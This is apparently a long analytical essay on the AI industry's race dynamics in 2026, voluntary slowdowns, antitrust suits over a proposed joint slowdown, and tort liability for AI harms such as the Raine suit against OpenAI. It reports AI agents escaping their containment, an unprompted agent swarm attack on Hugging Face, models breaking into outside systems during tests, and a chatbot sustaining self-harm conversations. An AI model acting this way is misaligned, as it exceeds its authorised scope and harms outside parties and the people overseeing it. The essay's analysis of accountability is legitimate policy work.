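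According to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, a Greek report on the resignation, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

Coxon made both the accountability objection and the structural reply. The two are consistent, because a company that cannot act responsibly under competition could still avoid his criticism by refusing to take part or by putting much more effort into changing the conditions. Coxon himself refused to take part, though he admitted that his leaving would not slow the race. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, faced a similar choice.

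Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. His statements made it hard for Anthropic to claim that it had not foreseen the danger.

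Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, would outpace people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

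He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to let the evaluators in regardless of what its competitors did, but it made no such promise about limiting its pace.

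Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not address the danger that worried Amodei most, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build a better one.

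### Why not just stop?

David Sacks, the investor who had mocked Anthropic's regulatory proposals in June, replied that if the companies were so worried, they could simply agree not to build the technology. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said that firms must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, according to a Reuters post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Landymore (2026) wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it," in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, when Altman called for limits again in November.

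The critics are right that each company sets its own schedule. Altman did not need Amodei's permission to delay training a model, and no law required either of them to release anything by a particular date. The usual reply, that a rival would go ahead anyway, is about what a delay would achieve and what the company would lose, and does not show that the company was unable to delay.

Sacks's version is different because he was talking about all of the companies. If every leading developer agreed to stop, none would lose its place to another, and much of the collective action problem would disappear. But agreements between competitors are legally suspect in the United States, and the AI companies were in court within a week of Amodei's essay.

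### The customers who sued

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, say the companies made an illegal deal to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs rely mostly on the statements of 12 September. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

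The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They argue that competition makes each company answer for its products, and that a joint slowdown lets all four avoid doing so. This is a legal version of the usual complaint that structural language lets companies off the hook.

Competition holds companies to account for things that customers notice. A subscriber who finds ChatGPT slow or inaccurate can switch to Claude. But as Askell and colleagues argued, customers put much less pressure on AI companies over safety. When a company's unreleased agents attack somebody else's servers, too few customers cancel their subscriptions to make such attacks unprofitable.

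American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who cite safety as a reason for restraining competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not revisit that decision itself. Courts are more tolerant when competitors write technical safety standards together, as many industries do. An agreement to test models in the same way would therefore be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay their release.

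The plaintiffs also have to prove that an agreement existed. Public praise for a competitor's essay is weaker evidence than a secret meeting, and Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow sounds more like a prediction that no deal would work than evidence of one.

SpaceXAI tried to split its part from the case and take it to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company leave. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

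Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. A waiver from officials might not have been enough. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue, so only Congress could have given the companies full protection.

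The suit therefore shows that antitrust law was a real obstacle to one way of slowing down, but left others open. The plaintiffs said they had no objection to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, or to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

### What they stopped without an agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow down several times. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. Heath (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised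 tasks.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training exercises, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In November, it announced a longer delay to its next model.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | February to June | Probably a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei |
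| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks in August | Training time, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks in August | Some testing and training time |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, with no fixed end date | "Real" competitive cost, according to OpenAI |
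| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | Any revenue the new model would have brought in |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A "very substantial" delay, according to Amodei |

The companies supplied nearly all the figures and descriptions in the table, and they have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large. But even if they didn't exaggerate, none of the pauses destroyed either company or drove its customers away. The claim that no company can slow down alone is therefore false for delays of weeks or a few months.

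A company might still not survive a pause of several years, because it would lose staff and investors as well as its lead. Nothing that happened in 2026 tests this. The pauses that year were also partial. OpenAI had begun to offer GPT-6 Astra to customers earlier in September, so it still had a new flagship to sell while it held back GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models in November.

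It is not clear that competitors copied the restraint. Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan website. However, a pause would backfire only if it made competitors speed up, and nobody has shown that Google sped up because the others had paused.

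### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei gave the fullest account of a voluntary delay in the second part of his essay, on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic would use the time to protect its next model against theft and improve the model's behaviour, and that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was unfinished in January. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees would follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

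Critics doubted that the delay amounted to much. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could check the new one. But the post also mentions some evidence that the delay was genuine. On 26 October, Anthropic listed it as a business risk in its filing for a public share sale, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. Securities law, though written to protect investors, gave outsiders a better reason to believe in the delay than any promise about safety did.

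Investors do not seem to have punished the company. Its shares rose 7 or 8 per cent on the day the essay came out. They might have risen anyway, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable, although Amodei wanted Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how small the offer was. He imagined that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the capabilities he feared, so the waits would total 84 days.

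The real slowdown would probably be shorter than that, because researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do work that takes just under 12 days with the new one, so the company would lose a little over two days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 15. Either rule gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next, but neither slows progress much unless the new model is far better than the old one, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

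This arithmetic makes Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait for itself harder to explain. If a wait sets a company back by much less time than the wait lasts, Anthropic could have adopted the 60 days it recommended to Congress without falling far behind. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

### Nobody knows what the others are doing

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and standards that every company would have to meet before crossing each new capability threshold.

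This describes a stag hunt, a game in which trust is enough for players to cooperate. If OpenAI is in that position, it mainly lacks information, most of which the companies control. Altman and Brockman offered to publish OpenAI's commercially sensitive figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Altman and Brockman also named no one to verify that companies kept to the standards, and no penalty for breaking them. Amodei wanted public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model.

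The evaluators could supply some of the missing information. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, began assessing Anthropic in October and reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But Mowshowitz wrote that the companies had not given evaluators everything an employee can see, because they wanted to protect their trade secrets. A company that complains it cannot see how careful its rivals are has good reason to open its own records first. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened theirs only in part.

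Amodei thought voluntary standards were worth pursuing while Congress deliberated because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government can act faster when it wants to, as the Trump administration had shown in June by forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models.

### Washington wanted to win

The federal government had spent most of the previous two years trying to remove restraints on AI. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to report safety tests. That July, the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan to achieve what it called global dominance in AI. *Winning the Race* recommended cutting regulation and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also proposed research on controlling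 AI systems and government testing of frontier models for national security risks, so the White House did not ignore the dangers. Sacks was one of the three people who signed the plan's introduction.

State governments could have acted instead, and some did. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that the bill singled out large models even when people used them for harmless purposes, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in his state. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic supported.

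In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Senate vote suggests that politicians of both parties did not feel strongly compelled to remove every restraint. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He chose to do this, though the order was weaker than the ban the Senate had rejected.

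When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But after Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and regular talks on superintelligence. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed both, but neither limits how fast anyone may build AI, and the accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

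### A race with China?

Trump's answer depends on the belief that China would win if America slowed down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, has argued that this belief is partly a story used to justify policy. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it encourages governments to cut corners and treat each other as enemies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he examined the claim that the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence, and found little sign that the Chinese government was trying to do so. Its policy focused on spreading useful AI through the economy, while American companies and politicians cited a race with China to resist regulation and win support for their own projects.

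Chinese law gives his argument some support. Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. These checks are largely about political content, and they don't show that Beijing worries about losing control of AI. Still, America's supposed rival in a race without rules has required approval before release, a step the American government has been reluctant to take.

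The rivalry is real in other ways. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and both countries' armed forces are adopting AI. Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, say openly that they want to build artificial general intelligence, whatever their government intends. Amodei thinks the leading American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A government can change its priorities in that time, so Chinese policy in 2025 is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if an American company came close to superintelligence.

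Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against the claim that any delay would let China win. A six-month lead leaves room for a delay of 60 or 90 days, but not for a pause of several years. For a pause that long, the United States would need China to slow down too, and US conduct has made that harder. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China while keeping the chip restrictions. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had an obvious interest in saying so, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the leading country had proposed a slowdown to protect its lead.

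### Which constraints were real?

A company that paused development for years starting in 2026 would have had rivals only months behind it, and no American law would have held them back. Agreeing with those rivals on a slower pace also carried legal risk. But a company could still have delayed a model for a few months, opened its records to evaluators, or supported a strict law.

The companies chose how far to go within those limits. Anthropic chose 14 days when it thought the law should require at least 60. OpenAI promised evaluators in September, then in November left open who would verify its shared standards. Trump signed an accord that nobody can enforce. The companies and Trump had reasons for these decisions, some of them good, but nobody forced them to decide as they did.

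The companies and governments had also created some of the constraints they later cited. Amodei called the race dangerous in September, a few years after he and his colleagues had added a strong competitor to it. Anthropic went public in November, raising more than $81 billion and gaining many more owners with an interest in its growth, although its charter as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh other interests. OpenAI had opposed the California bill that would have imposed the same duties on its main competitors. Brockman, who signed the November essay calling for shared limits, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict state AI laws. The federal government could have relieved the pressure on all of them with one rule, but it had put its effort into preventing states from regulating AI.

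Each leading company could therefore have slowed down briefly on its own, and Congress could have imposed a longer slowdown on companies in the United States. Only a slowdown of several years would also have needed China's cooperation. Competition explains why nobody wanted to go first, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each done so in small ways and survived.

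## Can the law hold companies to account when no single one caused the harm?

Judges dealt with harms that had several causes long before chatbots existed. They mainly used tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries. Some of their methods require someone to be at fault, while others let a victim collect damages even from a company that was careful.

### Two pipelines and one lake

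In the late 1940s, salt water from two companies' pipelines ran into a small lake in Texas and killed the owner's fish. The older rule would have made him prove how much damage each company had done, which nobody could do. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company* (1952), the Texas Supreme Court applied joint and several liability, which let him recover the whole loss from either company and left the two to divide the bill.

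The owner still had to prove that each company had done something wrong and that its water had reached the lake, but not that they had acted together. The same rule could apply to a talking toy if one company supplied the chatbot, another supplied the safety filter, and a child was injured because both were careless.

Many American states have since weakened the rule. In California, a 1986 ballot measure limited the rule to economic losses, such as medical bills, in most injury cases. For pain and grief, each defendant pays only in proportion to its fault. Suppose a jury finds a company 30 per cent at fault and awards the victim $1 million for medical costs and $2 million for pain. If the other defendants are bankrupt, the company owes the whole $1 million plus 30 per cent of the $2 million, or $1.6 million. A company can therefore save money by persuading a jury that many others share the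 blame, but it still owes its own share.

### Whose pills?

Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that each maker she sued should pay damages in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove it had not made those pills. She had to sue enough companies to cover a substantial share of the market.

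Suppose a woman's damages are $1 million and she sues makers with 40, 25 and 15 per cent of the market. They pay her $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000. If the companies that sold the other 20 per cent have closed, she cannot recover the remaining $200,000, because the court confirmed in 1988 that the surviving makers do not have to cover the missing share.

Across many cases, the largest maker pays for roughly the harm it caused, though it may seem unfair that it pays this woman, since it probably did not make her pills. If 1,000 women with the same damages sue, its pills will have injured about 400 of them. It will pay $400 million in all, roughly what it would owe if every woman could trace her pills.

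Courts have seldom extended this method, known as market-share liability, because few products are so alike. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because some makers' sales practices created more danger than others'. AI models also differ, and a user's account usually shows which one she used. Someone who cannot tell which program a fraudster used to clone her daughter's voice is closer to Sindell's position. But she would have to show that the makers' programs were defective, and a program isn't defective merely because a criminal used it.

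### Paying without being at fault

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California's courts adopted the rule in 1963, partly because manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

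An older form of strict liability covers unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The company pays for harm that results from the danger, however careful it was, so the victim does not need to prove a defect. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed applying this rule to the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems. He also wanted developers to carry insurance, and to pay extra damages when a harm showed that they had risked a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate for.

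Weil's proposal would help in a race because a developer could not defend itself by showing that its rivals took the same precautions. The main objection is that developers would pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost, which might keep useful products off the market. It would also be hard to decide which systems are dangerous enough to qualify.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) goes further and proposes strict-liability criminal offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. People usually accept strict liability more readily when it means having to pay than when it means a conviction, since a conviction implies blame.

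| Method | What the victim must prove | Does it need a culpable actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability for carelessness | Each defendant was careless and contributed to an injury that nobody can divide | Yes |
| Market-share liability | The defendants sold the same unsafe product, though not which of them injured her | Not always |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and caused the injury | No |
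| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the injury | No |
| Punitive damages, which punish the defendant | In California, someone in charge consciously disregarded other people's safety | Yes |

### The launch of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, claims strict liability and negligence and asks for punitive damages.

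The family alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-4o, later in the year, but he moved the launch to 13 May. They say OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The lawyers quote an employee who said that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

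Zwetsloot and Dafoe could have used this as an example of structural risk, since it involves a rival, a deadline and a shortened test. The Raines' lawyers use it to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive. They also list ten unnamed investors as defendants, alleging that they pressed the company to release the model early, knowing this would mean less testing. Structural accounts usually present pressure from investors as a background condition, but the lawyers treat it as something that particular people did.

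The family also makes allegations that have little to do with Google's event. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT used to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that five days before the launch OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal. Like Cruise's second operator, this is evidence that a safer alternative existed, in this case within OpenAI's own product.

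The hardest thing to prove may be that the shortened tests contributed to Adam's death. The family's own lawyers suggest that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. It scored 100 per cent on questions about self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. More weeks of the original tests might therefore have found nothing. The family would need to persuade a jury that, with more time, OpenAI would also have tested long conversations, or rely on the later changes to the rules. A race to launch in May 2024 does not explain those changes, which OpenAI made nine months afterwards.

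### Why "our rivals were hurrying" doesn't help

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman rushed a dangerous product to market "to try to win the AI race". He mentioned the race because it helps his clients.

In a negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. Losing customers to a rival is a real loss to the company, but it is mostly the rival's gain, and the public can still buy a product from one of them. Avoiding that loss is therefore a poor reason to expose the public to more danger. Avoiding a delay that would keep a life-saving product from patients would be a much better reason.

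A company also can't excuse itself by showing that everyone else was equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tugboats carried them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He also accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, so OpenAI could still offer evidence that other developers tested their models just as briefly. But if OpenAI itself had planned months of tests, as the Raines allege, a jury may take that plan as the standard.

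A company might argue that the harm would have happened anyway, because the user would have turned to a rival's chatbot. The structural reply depends on this kind of reasoning, but tort law generally deals with the injury that happened. Someone who pushes a man off a roof is liable even if another person was waiting to do it. Both can be right, because the structural reply is about how many people will get hurt in future and tort law is about who must pay for an injury that has already happened.

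Competition can also increase damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. The court noted that the Pinto had been a rush project and that Ford's managers knew of cheap ways to make the tank safer. The rushed schedule helped explain why they left the danger in place, but it did not excuse them.

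To win punitive damages from a company in California, a victim generally has to show that an officer, director or senior manager authorised or approved the misconduct. This is one reason the Raines' lawyers emphasise Altman's personal decisions. A lawyer who wrote only that "competitive pressure led to shorter testing" would have left out who approved it, which is a fact the lawyer needs to prove the claim.

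### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, that its terms of use barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. None of these arguments depends on competition. They shift responsibility towards the user, as Maitra and colleagues found that disclaimers do.

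OpenAI also has a more technical defence, because strict product liability applies to products, not services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". Lawyers disagree about how far an earlier case, a Florida suit over the death of a boy who had used Character.AI, settled the point. National Law Review says the judge treated the chatbot as a product for the product liability claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge let the claims proceed but left the question open, and that the parties settled before trial.

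Companies may also argue that federal law protects them from liability for what others post online, or that chatbot answers are protected speech. A recent California case about social media weakens both arguments. A jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the user could be compensated for harm from the apps' design, rather than their content. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

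The Raine case has moved slowly. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, but the Raines had opposed it. Lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expected them to join the same proceeding. The families were still in court when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* appeared on 1 December.

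State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general on 14 October. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of rushing releases with too little testing. Consumer protection laws generally let a state punish misleading claims without proving which customer each claim injured, so these cases may avoid some of the causation problems that the Raines face. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

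### "The AI did it"

A company could also blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, includes this case among several examples.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code). As an example of the defence lawmakers wanted to rule out, an analysis for the California Legislature described a system that misdiagnoses a patient, after which the defendants claim that its independence absolves them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee,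 labour unions supported the bill, and the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

AB 316 stops companies from blaming the software in lawsuits, which is roughly the change that critics of agentless descriptions want in newspapers. But defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was at fault, so OpenAI could still make its argument about Adam's misuse. AB 316 also does not create strict liability, so someone who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness.

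Foreseeability is likely to cause the most trouble, because the less predictable a system is, the easier it may be for its developer to say that nobody could have expected the harm. Philosophers call a version of this problem the responsibility gap. Krook traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, who argued that manufacturers cannot control machines that learn to act in ways their makers did not foresee. OpenAI has already used a related defence in a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

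Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact event. Developers know that chatbots give false answers, even though they can't predict each one. A post on the Blog of the APA argues that a company aware of gaps in its knowledge has a duty to test for what it doesn't know. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than it seems for familiar dangers. For new ones, strict liability would fill the gap by making the developer pay for the harm without finding it at fault.

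### Fines and audits

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, but the newest laws on frontier AI let officials act earlier. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, such as a large developer failing to publish or follow its safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states can penalise a company without showing that anyone was injured.

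SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom that is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Such a fine may not deter a lab racing its competitors, because a few weeks' lead could easily be worth more. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

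Audit requirements are less developed. California legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to use outside evaluators in many cases, but signing it is voluntary. Without an independent check, officials depend heavily on what a company discloses and on employees who report problems.

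The EU also dropped a proposed law that would have made suing easier. The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. New product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software and make it easier to prove a defect in complicated cases. But they cover harms such as injury and property damage, so they would not help someone who lost a job offer because a hiring system discriminated against her.

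### What no lawsuit reaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two difficulties with holding anyone liable. Harms from AI are often hard to trace to their source, and responsibility is spread among many actors. Joint liability helps with the second difficulty but much less with the first, because a victim who doesn't know that an AI system harmed her has nobody to sue. The rejected job applicant whom Deepak P. describes may be in that position.

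Other harms are easy to trace but lawful. An American company can usually replace its workers with software, and a translator who loses her clients to a cheaper program cannot sue its maker merely for competing with her. If a million people lose work in these ways, each may be able to name the company responsible, but none can sue it for the lost work alone.

Suing over the race between AI developers is also difficult. Courts usually require a particular injury, and most people endangered by the race have not suffered one yet. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left with enough money to compensate the victims.

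The closest comparison is probably climate change. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. He asked it to pay a fraction of a per cent of the cost of protection, matching its share of historical emissions. In May 2025, a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share, even though many others had contributed, but it dismissed his claim because the danger to his house was too small. A similar claim over an AI race would be harder, since scientists can measure a company's emissions but nobody has a way to measure how much one lab has sped up the others.

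Governments are better protected from lawsuits than companies are. Americans can sue the federal government for some kinds of carelessness, but not for policy decisions that the law leaves to officials. That exception would cover most choices about whether to regulate AI. In the drug-dosing case, the children's families could sue the firm that halved its tests, but probably not the regulator that had spent two years watching companies cut their testing.

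## Which way of describing AI harms keeps both pressures and choices in view?

A court only has to decide whether a particular defendant should pay, so it can leave out most of the background to a harm. Investigators, journalists and legislators need a fuller description. AI risk researchers have proposed several, and hospitals have debated a similar problem for more than twenty years.

### Sorting risks by who is accountable

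*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those people act as one group, and whether they act deliberately. Critch had already described the network of automated companies that slowly uses up what people need to live.

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who draw a "fault tree" that starts with an accident and splits into branches that together cover every possible case. They admitted that completeness alone is of little use, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. They chose to sort by accountability because it helps people decide where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

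Their tree has five questions about the creators of a technology. A "no" at any point settles the type of risk, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question about the creators | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | In 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes |
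| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot spreads so widely that whole groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous |
| Do they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that leads its users to create problems for one another |
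| Do they act for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Somebody converts delivery drones to carry explosives |

If every answer is yes, the risk is state weaponisation, such as mass killing by military drones. Of the examples, only the stock market crash happened. Regulators and exchanges reversed most of the damage, but Critch and Russell doubted that people would always be able to.

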